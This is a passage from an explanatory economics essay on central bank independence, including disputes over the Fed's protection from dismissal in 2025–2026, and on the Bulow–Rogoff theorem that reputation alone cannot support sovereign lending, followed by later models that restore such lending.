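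Long-run expectations are better evidence. In June 1984 inflation was about 4 percent, yet investors demanded more than 13 percent a year to lend to the government for ten years. Large budget deficits may explain part of that, but surveys also show slow learning. At the end of 1991, when inflation was about 3 percent, professional forecasters still expected it to average about 4 percent over the next ten years. Their forecast did not fall to 2.5 percent until the late 1990s. This looks more like people revising a belief a little with each year's evidence than like a trigger strategy, in which trust returns after a fixed punishment. It also fits Barro's version poorly, because in that version a longer record of low inflation does not reduce expected inflation.

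King and Lu (2022), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, tried to measure that belief. In their model, the public does not know whether the current policymaker can commit. Policymakers change from time to time, and the public learns about them from inflation, which no policymaker controls exactly. King and Lu used professional forecasters' published forecasts to estimate how likely the public thought commitment was at each date. The model reproduces the rise, fall and stabilisation of American inflation between 1969 and 2005. The Fed's estimated reputation falls during the inflation of the 1970s and recovers gradually after Volcker's tightening.

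Changes in reputation are enough to produce the observed pattern in the model, but this doesn't show that they actually caused it. Nobody observes reputation directly, and the movements in the forecasts that the model attributes to reputation might have another cause, such as better understanding of how monetary policy works.

Institutions also played a role in this episode. President Carter chose Paul Volcker, who was already known for opposing inflation, an example of the delegation Rogoff described. President Reagan reappointed Volcker in 1983. A chair whom the president could dismiss at will might not have kept the job when unemployment reached 10.8 percent. Experience under the same law had been very different earlier, when President Nixon put pressure on the Fed chair Arthur Burns. Drechsel has studied such pressure, including Nixon's, using records of contacts between presidents and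 Fed officials. According to investingLive's *White House pressure on the Fed risks stoking inflation and hurting markets*, Drechsel found that easing under political pressure raises inflation persistently without raising output. Legal independence evidently allowed the Fed to resist pressure but did not ensure that it would.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

By 2021 the main central banks had independence, inflation targets and a record of two or three decades of low inflation. None of this prevented the surge in inflation that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Annual inflation reached 9.1 percent in the United States in June 2022 and 10.6 percent in the euro area that October.

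Long-run inflation expectations rose only slightly. American forecasters' average prediction for the next ten years rose from about 2.2 percent in early 2021 to just under 3 percent at the end of 2022, then fell back. In the ECB's survey, uncertainty about inflation five years ahead rose much less than uncertainty about the coming year. The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent in 2023. By June 2023, inflation was down to 3 percent, and unemployment had stayed at 4 percent or lower throughout. Volcker had reduced inflation by a few more points, but in doing so caused the highest unemployment since the 1930s.

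The reputation earned since then may explain part of the difference, because people who expect inflation to return to 2 percent do not build 9 percent into their next wage claim, which leaves the bank less to undo. But the shocks were different as well. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, traced most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages, which partly reversed without help from the Fed. Steady long-run expectations are therefore stronger evidence that the public trusted central banks than the limited economic damage from the disinflation, since fading shocks would have reduced inflation anyway.

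We also can't use the surge to separate trust in the bankers from trust in the laws that protect them, because these countries had both. Turkey had lost both kinds of trust. Its central bank was legally independent, but President Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. In late 2021 the bank cut its interest rate from 19 to 14 percent while inflation was rising, and inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. The case supports the older finding that turnover of governors matters more than the wording of the statute.

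### Can a president dismiss the central bankers?

Since 2025 the Fed's protection against dismissal has been in dispute. President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in July 2025 reports spread that he was about to fire Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair. Morningstar's *Will Trump Really Fire Powell?* records that the yield on two-year government bonds fell that day from 3.97 to 3.87 percent, while the thirty-year yield rose from 4.97 to 5.08 percent. The inflation game would predict this if investors feared that a more compliant Fed would lower interest rates soon and allow higher inflation later. Trump denied the reports, and the stock market recovered.

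The next month Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud from before she took office, which she denies. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay while the case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that the for-cause protection is constitutional, that courts can review a dismissal, and that a governor must first receive notice and a chance to respond. The majority asked for a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not define the term, and left open whether the allegation against Cook would meet it.

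On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Fed is for now the only exception to the general rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will. The majority based the exception on history, comparing the Fed to the national banks that Congress founded in 1791 and 1816. The justices disagreed somewhat less about the Fed's status than the narrow vote suggests, since Justices Alito and Barrett objected in their dissents mainly to settling so much at an early stage of the case. But Barrett also saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

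Pressure has continued by other routes. In January 2026, news broke that the Justice Department was investigating Powell over testimony about a building renovation. Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026) shows that the ten-year yield rose and the dollar fell. The odds on a prediction market that Powell would leave early rose from 8 to 16.5 percent, then fell back to about 8 after some Republican senators objected and the White House softened its position. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that a judge later threw out subpoenas in the case and the department dropped it. Powell's term as chair ended in 2026, but Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, describes how he stayed on as an ordinary governor under the new chair, Kevin Warsh, denying the president a vacancy to fill.

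The Supreme Court's ruling allowed Trump to try again to dismiss Cook with proper notice, and in October the White House set up a three-member committee to hear the charges against her. Its members include Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser. Cook has refused to appear, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), and her lawyer calls the panel "a façade". EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) gives the hearing date as December 14. Cook is still in office more than fifteen months after the first attempt to dismiss her. So far this supports the reply to the "mere veil" objection, since revoking the Fed's independence has proved slow, public and difficult, though the attempt may still succeed.

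Baretti and colleagues measured how markets respond to political pressure on the Fed. They used three language models to sort Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025, and kept cases in which a serving politician publicly called for lower or higher rates. Each call for lower rates reduced the rate investors expected in the current month by 0.91 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the only alternatives are no change and a standard quarter-point cut, that raises the probability of a cut by 3.7 percentage points. The effect faded beyond three months, and the compensation investors wanted for future inflation did not change. Investors seem to have expected the Fed to give way slightly without abandoning its inflation goal.

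Politicians tend to ask for lower rates when the economy is weak, and investors would then expect a cut anyway. To test whether this explained investors' response to these calls, Baretti and colleagues compared periods when the president's party had appointed most of the Fed's board with periods when it had not. The response to each call was about 1.5 basis points larger when the party had appointed most of the board. A weak economy would justify the same cut under either board, so at least part of the response seems to reflect politics.

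These averages come mostly from speeches and interviews, and may not show how markets would react to an attempt to dismiss a governor. The effect per call was also larger outside Trump's presidencies, at 1.58 basis points, perhaps because investors stop reacting to something they hear almost daily. Preliminary work by Frankovic and Karau, which Baretti and colleagues cite, found a different pattern in Trump's second term. Expected short-term rates still fell after political interventions, but gold prices and measures of market volatility rose, which suggests that investors were worried about more than the next rate decision. When markets stay calm, prices don't show whether investors trust the Fed's officials or the courts that protect them.

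The larger response under a friendly board also suggests that investors pay attention to appointments, which rules about dismissal don't restrict. A president who cannot fire governors can still replace them when their seats become vacant, but only with the Senate's consent. After the Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, Irwin (2026) judged in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* that the Senate would probably block any nominee it considered too close to the administration.

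## Why did Bulow and Rogoff argue that a reputation for repayment cannot support lending?

A country can protect a promise of low inflation by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. Foreign lenders have no similar institution to protect them inside the country that owes them money, so economists turned to reputation to explain why governments repay. In the late 1980s, Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, the critic of Barro and Gordon's model, proved that this explanation fails. A government that stops paying can put the money it owed into savings or insurance abroad, which will serve it better than the loans did.

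### Repaying for fear of exclusion

During the 1970s, oil exporters deposited large sums with Western banks, and the banks lent heavily to developing countries. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, wrote that 96 of these countries owed private lenders $32 billion in long-term debt in 1972 and $161 billion in 1978. The lenders had little legal protection. A borrower's courts might refuse to hear a creditor's case, and courts elsewhere often treated foreign states as immune. The United States had also stopped using force to collect debts by the 1930s.

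Lenders could still refuse to lend again to a country that defaults. Eaton and Gersovitz noted that this threat does not deter a country that plans to borrow for some years and then stop for good. It will default as soon as its payments would exceed its new loans, and lenders who foresee this will lend it nothing. But most countries will need to borrow again. A country that borrows after a failed harvest knows that another harvest will fail one day, so it repays in good years to keep its access to loans.

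Suppose a country's output alternates between 111 in good years and 90 in bad years. The interest rate and the country's discount rate are both 10 percent. Its yearly utility, a measure of how well off it is, equals −1/c, where c is its consumption, so an extra unit of consumption raises utility more in a bad year than in a good one. The country borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in the good year that follows, so it consumes 100 every year.

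When a repayment of 11 falls due, the country can compare two futures. (The totals below multiply utility by 1,000 to make them easier to read.) If it repays, it consumes 100 for ever. At a 10 percent discount rate, a constant yearly amount starting now is worth 11 times itself, so the total is −10 × 11 = −110.0. If it defaults, and can then neither borrow nor save, it consumes 111 this year, 90 the next, and so on for ever. The total is

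−1,000 × [1/111 + 1/(1.1 × 90)] / (1 − 1/1.21) = −110.1.

Repaying is only slightly better than defaulting. By the same calculation, the country would stop repaying if it borrowed more than about 10.9 in each bad year. Eaton and Gersovitz called this limit the credit ceiling, and argued that it is higher for countries whose income varies more. If output in the example varied half as much, between 105.5 and 95, the country would like to borrow 5 in each bad year, but lenders could trust it to repay only 0.9, because losing access to credit does less harm to a steadier economy. When bad years are unpredictable, more variability could raise or lower the ceiling, because a long run of bad years can itself push a country into default.

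Eaton and Gersovitz also explained why lenders cannot deter default by charging defaulters higher interest on later loans. A country that does not intend to repay is indifferent to the interest rate, and each new loan increases the amount it can default on.

### A deposit abroad

Being shut out of borrowing hurts the country only if it has no other way to even out its consumption between good and bad years. Suppose foreign banks will still accept its deposits. In a good year, when it owes its lenders 11, it defaults, deposits 10 and consumes the remaining 101. The next year is bad, so it withdraws the deposit with interest, 11 in total, and consumes 101 again. In the following good year it deposits 10 again.

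| | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years | Total utility when repayment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay and keep borrowing | 111 − 11 = 100 | 90 + 10 = 100 | −110.0 |
| Default, then neither borrow nor save | 111 | 90 | −110.1 |
| Default, then save abroad | 111 − 10 = 101 | 90 + 11 = 101 | −108.9 |

The defaulter consumes 1 more every year forever. At 10 percent interest, that stream is worth 11 today, the same as the repayment it kept. Lenders can work this out, so they never make the loan. A smaller loan would fail for the same reason. If the country borrowed only 5 in bad years and repaid 5.5 in good ones, it could default, save in the same way, and consume 0.5 more every year. A longer punishment would not help either, because exclusion in the example is already permanent.

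The lack of credit harms this country less than one might expect. It can consume only 90 in its first bad year, but from the first good year onwards it can save and consume 101 every year.

A deposit works well here because good and bad years alternate. If each year is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of the year before, the country needs insurance. Lenders could provide it informally by taking 10.5 from the country in a good year and paying it 10.5 in a bad one, so that it always consumes 100.5. If default left the country with no protection, it would prefer to keep paying. But suppose it stops paying and buys a policy from a foreign insurer that pays out 21 if the next year is bad. The fair price is half of 21, discounted by a year, or 9.55. The country then consumes 111 − 9.55 in a good year and 90 + 21 − 9.55 in a bad one, which is 101.45 either way. It pays the first premium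 with the money it withheld from its lenders.

Bulow and Rogoff call such a policy a cash-in-advance contract. The country pays first and later receives an amount that depends on what has happened but is never negative. Because the country never owes the insurer anything, the insurer does not need to trust it. A bank deposit is the simplest case.

### Theorem 1

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that some version of this manoeuvre defeats every loan that rests on reputation alone. Their country is too small to affect the world interest rate r, and it deals with competing foreign investors who care only about their average return. In year t it produces output y and makes a payment P to its lenders, which is negative when it receives a loan. The payment can depend in any way on what has happened so far. The market value of its debt is the expected value of all payments from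 now on, minus all new loans, discounted to today:

D(t) = expected value of P(t) + P(t+1)/(1+r) + P(t+2)/(1+r)² + …

W(t) is the same sum with output in place of payments, so it is the value of everything the country will ever produce. In the first example, W is 1,111 at the start of a good year and 1,100 at the start of a bad one. The debt is worth 11 at the start of a good year and, before the new loan, zero at the start of a bad one.

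The proof turns on the moment when debt is largest relative to future output. Let k be the highest value that D/W ever reaches, which in the example is 11/1,111, or 1/101. Suppose that k is above zero. The country waits until the ratio reaches k, then defaults and sets up a fund abroad. It manages the fund so that at the start of every later year it is worth

kW(t) − D(t),

where D is now the value the old debt would have had if the country had gone on paying. At the moment of default this amount is zero, so the country needs no savings to begin. Afterwards it can never be negative, because the debt would never have exceeded the share k of future output. The country can therefore hold the whole fund in cash-in-advance contracts, and no turn of events will leave it owing money.

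To keep the fund at that value, the country has to pay in P − ky each year, or take money out when this figure is negative. Under the loan it would have paid P. It therefore has ky more to consume in every year after default, whatever happens. In the example it puts 9.90 into the fund in a good year, when it would have paid its lenders 11. In the following bad year it takes out 10.89, when it would have borrowed 10. (The gains of 1.10 and 0.89 have the same total value as the steady gain of 1 from the plain deposit.)

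The country would gain by defaulting whenever k is above zero, so k must be zero and the country can never owe anything. If the ratio approaches k without reaching it, the country still gains by defaulting once the ratio is close enough.

This argument requires only that the country prefer more consumption to less. Eaton and Gersovitz's comparison depended on the formula −1/c and on the discount rate because exclusion brought more consumption in good years and less in bad ones, and the country had to weigh one against the other. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter consumes more in every year and every circumstance, so a country would default however much it feared bad harvests or cared about the future.

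The theorem does not depend on how lenders form their expectations either. They may follow a trigger strategy or be unsure of the country's tastes, provided they know that it prefers more to less. The theorem therefore does not cover Barro's committed type, which would repay even when default made it richer. Lenders could safely lend to such a government if they were sure of its type.

The timing of default is easier to see without uncertainty, as in a later proof by Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017) in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks*. In that proof, the country defaults when the present value of its debt has peaked. If a country borrows 100 in one year and 90 in the next at 10 percent interest, it owes 220 in the third year. It is due to pay 120 of that in the third year and a final 110 in the fourth. If it defaulted in the second year, it would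 lose the new loan of 90, which it has no savings to replace. By the third year only repayments remain, so it loses nothing by defaulting. Lenders who foresee this will refuse to lend the 90. The debt would then peak in the second year, at 110, and the country would default on that, so nobody makes the first loan.

This argument does not apply to a debt that never peaks. If a country's output grew by 12 percent a year forever and the interest rate were 10 percent, it could repay every old loan with a new one and never use any of its own output. Bulow and Rogoff exclude such Ponzi schemes by assuming that W is finite, which roughly means that the interest rate exceeds the growth rate in the long run. Some of the later replies to the theorem start from this assumption.

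### What direct sanctions can support

Governments do borrow abroad, so lenders must have some other way to make them repay. Bulow and Rogoff pointed to direct sanctions, such as seizing a defaulter's assets or obstructing its trade. Their second theorem shows that if sanctions can reduce a defaulter's output by some amount each year, the value of its debt can never exceed the expected present value of those losses.

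In the example, suppose creditors can cost a defaulter 0.5 a year by interfering with its exports. A loss of 0.5 a year, starting now and lasting forever, has a present value of 5.5, so the country will repay up to 5.5 in a good year and lenders can lend 5 in a bad one. If they lend 10, the country defaults, saves abroad, and consumes 100.5 every year net of the penalty, which is still more than 100. To support the loan of 10, the penalty must be at least 1 a year, because that is how much the defaulter gains by saving.

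Bulow and Rogoff set aside the part of the debt that sanctions support and apply the first argument to the rest. If any debt remains, at some point the country would again do better to default, accept the sanctions, and save. A perfect repayment record therefore adds nothing to the amount a country can borrow. In the published version, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) called the distinction between sanctions and reputation "critically important" for choosing among policies on developing-country debt.

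### The limits that Bulow and Rogoff stated

A default may damage a country's dealings outside the loan market. For example, several countries might keep their tariffs low only as long as none of them raises tariffs or defaults, so a default would start a trade war. Bulow and Rogoff accept that this could support some lending, but point out that their second theorem still applies because the debt cannot exceed the cost of the trade war. However, if the trade war would start because other governments no longer trusted the defaulter, Bulow and Rogoff have conceded that its reputation can support a loan. The theorem rules out lending based on reputation only when losing that reputation affects nothing but future borrowing.

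The theorem also requires competition among foreign banks and insurers, because the defaulter in the examples takes its business elsewhere. If its old lenders offered something that nobody else did, such as long experience of its economy, it would repay up to the cost of switching to new institutions. Bulow and Rogoff judged this cost to be small compared with what most developing countries owed, but they did not try to measure it.

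The argument is harder to sustain when a country cannot buy insurance against the risks it faces. An insurer that promises 21 in a bad year needs a contract that defines a bad year and a court that can verify one. Lenders who know the country well may recognise a bad year that nobody could prove in court and accept a smaller payment, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's account of excusable default. A country that defaulted without such an excuse would then lose protection it could not buy elsewhere.

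Bulow and Rogoff doubted that this could explain much debt. If many competing lenders can all see that a shock has happened, they saw little reason why a contract could not cover it. Much of a small country's risk also comes from world prices, which a defaulter could hedge by buying suitable assets abroad. A country that borrows only to cover predictable seasonal swings can use a deposit instead and needs no insurance. These replies are more convincing for a country whose income depends on the price of copper or coffee than for one facing an earthquake or a political crisis, since few foreign assets gain value when one small country has a disaster.

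Bloise and colleagues studied a related problem, in which neither the loans nor the savings available after default cover every risk. Some kinds of future income then have no market price, so a country's future output has a range of reasonable values. Given a technical condition, the theorem still holds if even the highest of these values is finite. If only the lowest is finite, saving enough to replace the lost loans may be too expensive. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2018) built on such cases in *Sustainable Debt* to argue that reputation can support lending.

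Private information also weakens the result. Suppose foreign insurers can see how much a country produces but not how much it has invested. They might take a default as a sign that the country has let its factories run down. They would then expect more bad years and charge it more for insurance, which could leave it worse off than if it had kept repaying the loan. The theory places no limit on what insurers may believe after a default that nobody expected, so it allows many outcomes. Bulow and Rogoff left the question open but conjectured that their conclusion would survive, partly because they suspected most governments know little more about their national economy than their main lenders do.

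Bulow and Rogoff were more critical of models that give reputation a role by restricting what a country may do with its own money. In some of these models, a country can buy foreign machinery only with newly borrowed funds, even if it holds plenty of foreign currency, so it has a reason to repay in order to keep borrowing. They replied that what a country can buy depends on how much money it has, and that a lender able to block its purchases is imposing a direct sanction.

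They also raised Rogoff's coordination objection, that many potential lenders would have to agree on how long to shut a defaulter out. The law can help by giving old creditors an equal claim with new ones, since a new lender may then have to share what it collects. But then the lenders' legal rights, rather than the defaulter's reputation, are keeping it out of the market.

### Rescheduling as a bargain

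If sanctions support lending, we still need to explain how much a debtor in difficulty pays. In 1984 alone, 19 countries rescheduled $136 billion of debt, agreeing new payment terms with their creditors. By July 1987, banks were selling Mexican debt for 53 cents on the dollar and Peruvian debt for 11 cents. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, treat a debtor's payments as the outcome of a bargain that the debtor and its creditors can reopen at any time.

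In the model, a country produces goods that are worth more abroad than at home. If it tries to export them while in default, its creditors can seize or obstruct part of the trade. The two sides take turns proposing how much the country will pay to ship its goods without interference. Either can refuse and make a counteroffer later, but both sides lose by waiting, because the goods deteriorate in storage, the country's leaders want to consume now, and the creditors could be earning interest elsewhere.

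Suppose the goods are worth 30 a year abroad and 5 at home, and that trading in default would cost the country 80 percent of their value abroad, or 24. Earlier models assumed that creditors could collect the full 24, as if they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the two sides alternate offers, each side's share depends on how impatient the other is. Suppose the goods lose 10 percent of their value a year in storage, and the yearly discount rate is 20 percent for the country and 10 percent for the banks. Waiting then costs the country 30 percent a year and the banks 20 percent, so the banks get 30/50 of the revenue of 30, or 18. At 10 percent interest, payments of 18 a year are worth 180, so lenders will never advance more than that.

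The payment can also be lower than this. If the goods were worth 24 at home, the country could credibly threaten to keep them, so the banks could collect no more than the 6 it gains from trade. If trading in default cost the country only 15 percent of the revenue, it would pay no more than 4.5. In general, the payment is the lowest of the bargaining share, the gain from trade, and the loss from trading in default. Peruvian officials estimated that getting round sanctions would cost their country 10 to 15 percent of its trade, so the loss from trading in default may often be what limits the payment.

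In the model, an unexpected rise in the banks' interest rate reduces what the country pays. If the rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, the banks become more eager to get their money out and lend it elsewhere. Their share in the first case falls from 60 to about 55 percent, so the country pays 16.4 a year instead of 18. Bulow and Rogoff suggest this is one reason the high interest rates of the early 1980s so sharply reduced the value of bank loans to developing countries.

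Creditors in this model never impose sanctions, because both sides gain by reaching a deal first, but the threat of sanctions still determines how much the debtor pays. The model also predicts that the two sides settle at once, which real debtors and creditors often do not. Bulow and Rogoff attributed the immediate settlement to their assumption that each side knows everything about the other, and thought that a model with private information might explain the delays.

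### Are forgiven debts forgotten?

The subtitle of *Sovereign Debt*, *Is to Forgive to Forget?*, refers to debt relief. Some economists had warned that relief could hurt poor countries because they would lose their reputation for repayment. Bulow and Rogoff disagreed, writing that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten." If that reputation never supported any lending, a country loses nothing by giving it up, and it gains whatever its creditors agree to cancel.

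In their bargaining model, a country that owes 300 on paper but can be made to pay only 18 a year has a debt worth 180. If its creditors cancel a tenth of the 300, it still owes more than they can collect, so its payments stay the same. Relief helps a debtor only when it reduces what the debtor would actually have paid, so Bulow and Rogoff expected heavily indebted countries to gain very little from proposals to forgive 10 or 20 percent of their debts.

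The two theories also lead to different advice about the law. Bulow and Rogoff argued that if reputation alone supported lending, lenders would be just as willing to have disputes heard in the borrower's own courts. But governments usually issue international debt in a financial centre such as New York or London, whose courts then have jurisdiction (Aguiar and Amador, 2013, *Sovereign Debt*). This is good evidence that lenders value their legal rights, though it doesn't show that those rights are the only reason countries repay. Since the 1970s, American and British law has allowed governments to waive their immunity when they borrow, which gives creditors a better chance in court. Bulow (2002) proposed repealing these provisions for developing countries, so that a government's debts would fall as far as possible under its own courts.

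### A safe place for the money

The theorem depends above all on the borrower being able to save or buy insurance after it defaults. Its creditors must be unable to reach the money, and the bank or insurer must keep its own promise to pay.

Eaton and Gersovitz had warned that this might fail because creditors could confiscate a defaulter's assets abroad, leaving it with stores of wealth that earn no interest, such as gold. In the running example, defaulting is better than repaying even if the country can save only in gold. It does best by storing about 8.1 in each good year and using it up in the next bad one, so that it consumes 102.9 in good years and 98.1 in bad ones. Its total utility is then −109.4, compared with −110.0 from repaying. Fear of exclusion would make the country repay only if it lost more than about 18 percent of whatever it stored.

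Bulow and Rogoff believed that creditors' power to seize foreign assets is what stops real countries from defaulting and switching to cash-in-advance contracts. They excluded that power from their argument because they were testing the claim that lending could survive without direct sanctions, and seizure is one. Supporters of reputation therefore face a dilemma, since the law is supporting the loan if creditors can seize a defaulter's savings, and the country will default if its savings are safe.

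Bulow and Rogoff's argument assumes that courts in the lenders' countries will force a bank to honour a defaulter's deposit but will not help unpaid creditors seize it. Aguiar and Amador note that the legal system that makes the deposit safe could also enforce the punishment for default. Without any courts, the defaulter would have to trust the foreign bank to honour the deposit, and several replies to the theorem build on this need for trust.

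The need for an outside option also explains why the theorem does not apply to inflation. A country that defaults on one group of lenders can take its money to a bank outside the loan. But a government that breaks a promise of low inflation must deal with the same workers and bondholders the next year, and nobody abroad can sell it lower expected inflation at home.

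## Which changes to the assumptions bring reputation-based lending back?

Bulow and Rogoff's theorem assumes that a country that defaults can save with a bank that keeps its word, at an interest rate above its economy's growth rate. It also assumes that the country loses nothing outside the loan market, and that lenders know it always prefers more money to less. Economists have dropped each of these assumptions, and lending comes back every time. But the country's reason for repaying is often no longer the one Eaton and Gersovitz gave, fear of losing access to loans.

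### When a default costs trust elsewhere

A government needs the trust of many others besides its lenders, such as foreign firms deciding whether to build a mine. Cole and Kehoe (1992), in *Reputational Spillover Across Relationships with Enduring and Transient Benefits*, assumed that these others are unsure whether the government is honest, meaning that it values keeping its word for its own sake. A default shows everyone who was relying on the government's honesty that it is not honest.

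The country in the last section's example borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in each good one, and it would gain 1 a year by defaulting and saving abroad. Suppose every year foreign firms also bring in new mining equipment and pay 2 in taxes. The government could instead seize the equipment, which is worth 8, but then no firm would come back.

| | Consumption every year |
|---|---|
| Repay the loan and leave the mines alone | 102 |
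| Default without losing the firms' trust | 103 |
| Default, lose the firms' trust and seize the equipment | 101.7 |

If the firms would ignore a default, the country defaults, as the theorem predicts, but if a default would make them leave, the country does better to repay.

Cole and Kehoe call the benefits of the mines enduring, because the government could never end the relationship without loss. Once the country can save abroad, the benefits of the loan are transient, because the country can default without loss when its debt has peaked. Lenders foresee this, so transient benefits cannot support trust. Adding a second group of lenders would not help, because the theorem also applies to the combined debt.

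The mines can support the loan because their future taxes are worth more to the government than what it would gain by seizing the equipment. Those taxes are worth 20 today, while seizure brings only 6 more than this year's taxes. Lenders could therefore trust the country to repay at most the difference, 14, in a good year.

This reply leaves much of Bulow and Rogoff's argument intact. They had already allowed for damage to a country's other dealings, and a reputation in the loan market alone still supports no lending. The reply also depends on what the firms infer from a default. They might decide that a government can cheat distant bondholders and still treat its miners well. They might also see that even a dishonest government would lose more than it gained by seizing their equipment, and stay for that reason. A default therefore drives away only partners who were relying on the government's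 honesty rather than its interests.

### When banks cannot be trusted either

In the theorem, foreign banks always honour a defaulter's deposits. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, showed that reputation can support a large amount of borrowing if bankers can default too, because a good relationship with them then brings enduring benefits. If bankers must keep their contracts with governments, the benefits are only transient and support no debt.

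*Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) models lending when neither the borrower nor the lenders can commit to future payments. A country with an unsteady income trades with several lenders whose incomes are steady. No court can make any of them pay, so each makes a payment only if it expects to gain from the payments that follow.

A bank that takes a deposit of 10 from a country that has defaulted owes the country 11 the next year. If the bank pays, and goes on taking 10 in good years and returning 11 in bad ones, it ends up 11 worse off in present value than if it keeps the money now. So it keeps the money, and the country, expecting this, never makes the deposit. A fair deposit is a loan to the bank, and the bank has no more reason to repay it than Bulow and Rogoff's country had to repay its loan. Without deposits, the country in the example gets a total utility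 of −110.0 from repaying and −110.1 from defaulting, so it repays.

However, a bank might keep its promise if taking deposits were profitable enough. If it returned only 9.09 of every 10 deposited, the prospect of the next deposit would be just enough to make it pay. Even on these poor terms, the country's total utility after default would be −109.9, slightly higher than if it repaid.

Kletzer and Wright close this gap with a threat to "cheat the cheater". The new bank pays out in a bad year only because it expects another deposit in the next good one. When that year comes, the original lender can offer to take the country back in return for a smaller payment, and the country accepts and abandons the new bank. A bank that foresees this has no future business to protect, so it keeps the first deposit. A new lender that offered the defaulter a loan would risk losing the money, because the original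 lender could tempt the country away just as repayment fell due. Other lenders therefore refuse to deal with the defaulter out of self-interest. Kletzer and Wright note that the economic historian Avner Greif found similar punishments among the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean.

The original lender also needs a reason to carry out its threat. Permanent exclusion would hurt both sides, and they would gain by agreeing to forget the default. In Kletzer and Wright's model, the lender instead stops all payments until the country makes one large enough to give the lender the whole gain from starting again. This is as bad for the country as permanent exclusion, because either way it is no better off than with no lender at all. But the punishment may last only one year, and the lender has no reason to end it early because it collects the payment at the end.

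Lending still depends on how patient the country is. In a country whose output varies by 4 percent (the Latin American average in the 1980s) and whose people are strongly averse to risk, lenders can partly smooth consumption if the country's discount rate is below about 9 percent a year, and completely if it is below about 4 percent. If people are somewhat less averse to risk, these limits fall to about 5 and 2 percent.

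In this account, the purpose of a loan contract is to show other lenders who is already dealing with the country. Its terms matter little because no court will enforce them. Kletzer and Wright compare the contract to a "tombstone" advertisement, the notice that banks publish after completing a deal.

The disagreement with Bulow and Rogoff is therefore mainly about whom courts can bind. If courts bind banks but not countries, a country can buy insurance abroad but cannot borrow. If courts bind neither, it can borrow but cannot buy insurance. Kletzer and Wright point out that poor countries mostly obtain short-term loans, which they often renegotiate, and very little insurance. This fits the case where courts bind neither, but courts in New York and London do make banks honour deposits.

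Bulow and Rogoff wrote that their result holds even if banks cannot commit themselves, but Kletzer and Wright dispute this. Bulow and Rogoff's claim is somewhat stronger if a country can store goods at home. Kletzer and Wright assume that goods perish, so a country without a trustworthy bank has no way to save. If the country in the running example could store gold, it would default. Kletzer and Wright's argument also requires every lender to know the country's full payment history. They prove only that a lending equilibrium exists, not that lenders would reach it, so Rogoff's question of how people settle on one threat among many remains open.

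### When interest rates are low enough to roll debt over for ever

The theorem also assumes that the interest rate exceeds the country's growth rate in the long run. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt*, studied an economy where this assumption fails. A defaulter in that economy can never borrow again but can still save, as Bulow and Rogoff assumed.

Suppose that output alternates between 110 and 90 without growing, and that the interest rate is zero. The country borrows 10 in bad years and repays 10 in good ones, so it always consumes 100. If it defaults in a good year, it can deposit the 10 it owed and withdraw it in the next bad year, but it still consumes 100 every year. It gains nothing by defaulting, because it needs the 10 as savings, which earn no interest. At 10 percent, the same manoeuvre brought in 1 a year for ever. In a growing economy, the interest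 rate only has to be as low as the growth rate for this gain to disappear.

Such rates can arise on their own, because when the risk of default limits how much anyone can borrow, savers have few places to put their money and interest rates fall. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that in equilibrium each borrower's debt limit is just high enough for it to repay its old debt with new loans.

This reply keeps Bulow and Rogoff's logic but rejects one of its premises. A country at its debt limit never has to pay out of its own output, so its debt resembles a bubble, which has value today only because somebody will buy it tomorrow. If interest rates rose permanently above the growth rate, the theorem would apply again and reputation alone could no longer sustain the debt.

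### When settling an old debt restores trust

In the remaining models, lenders do not know what kind of government they face. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) offers an explanation of why defaulters often pay part of their old debts years later, when nobody can make them. In its model, every government cares about its citizens, but only while it remains in power. An unstable government expects to fall soon, so it gives the future less weight than a stable government does. Lenders cannot see which kind is in power or when one replaces the other.

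When a government defaults, lenders conclude that it is unstable. Waiting can restore some trust, because a stable government may have taken over. Suppose that each year an unstable government has a 20 percent chance of giving way to a stable one, and a stable government has a 2 percent chance of giving way to an unstable one. Lenders then see a 20 percent chance of a stable government one year after the default and about a 70 percent chance after six years. At some point they lend again, at a high interest rate. If the country repays, they raise their estimate to 98 percent and the rate falls.

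But a stable government would rather not wait, and it can show that it is stable by settling part of the old debt. Suppose that borrowing and repaying is worth 40 a year to the country, while borrowing as much as possible and then defaulting is worth 100 once. A stable government values a benefit next year at 0.8 of the same benefit this year, and an unstable one values it at 0.4. The example ignores risk aversion. If a government settles this year, it can borrow again next year.

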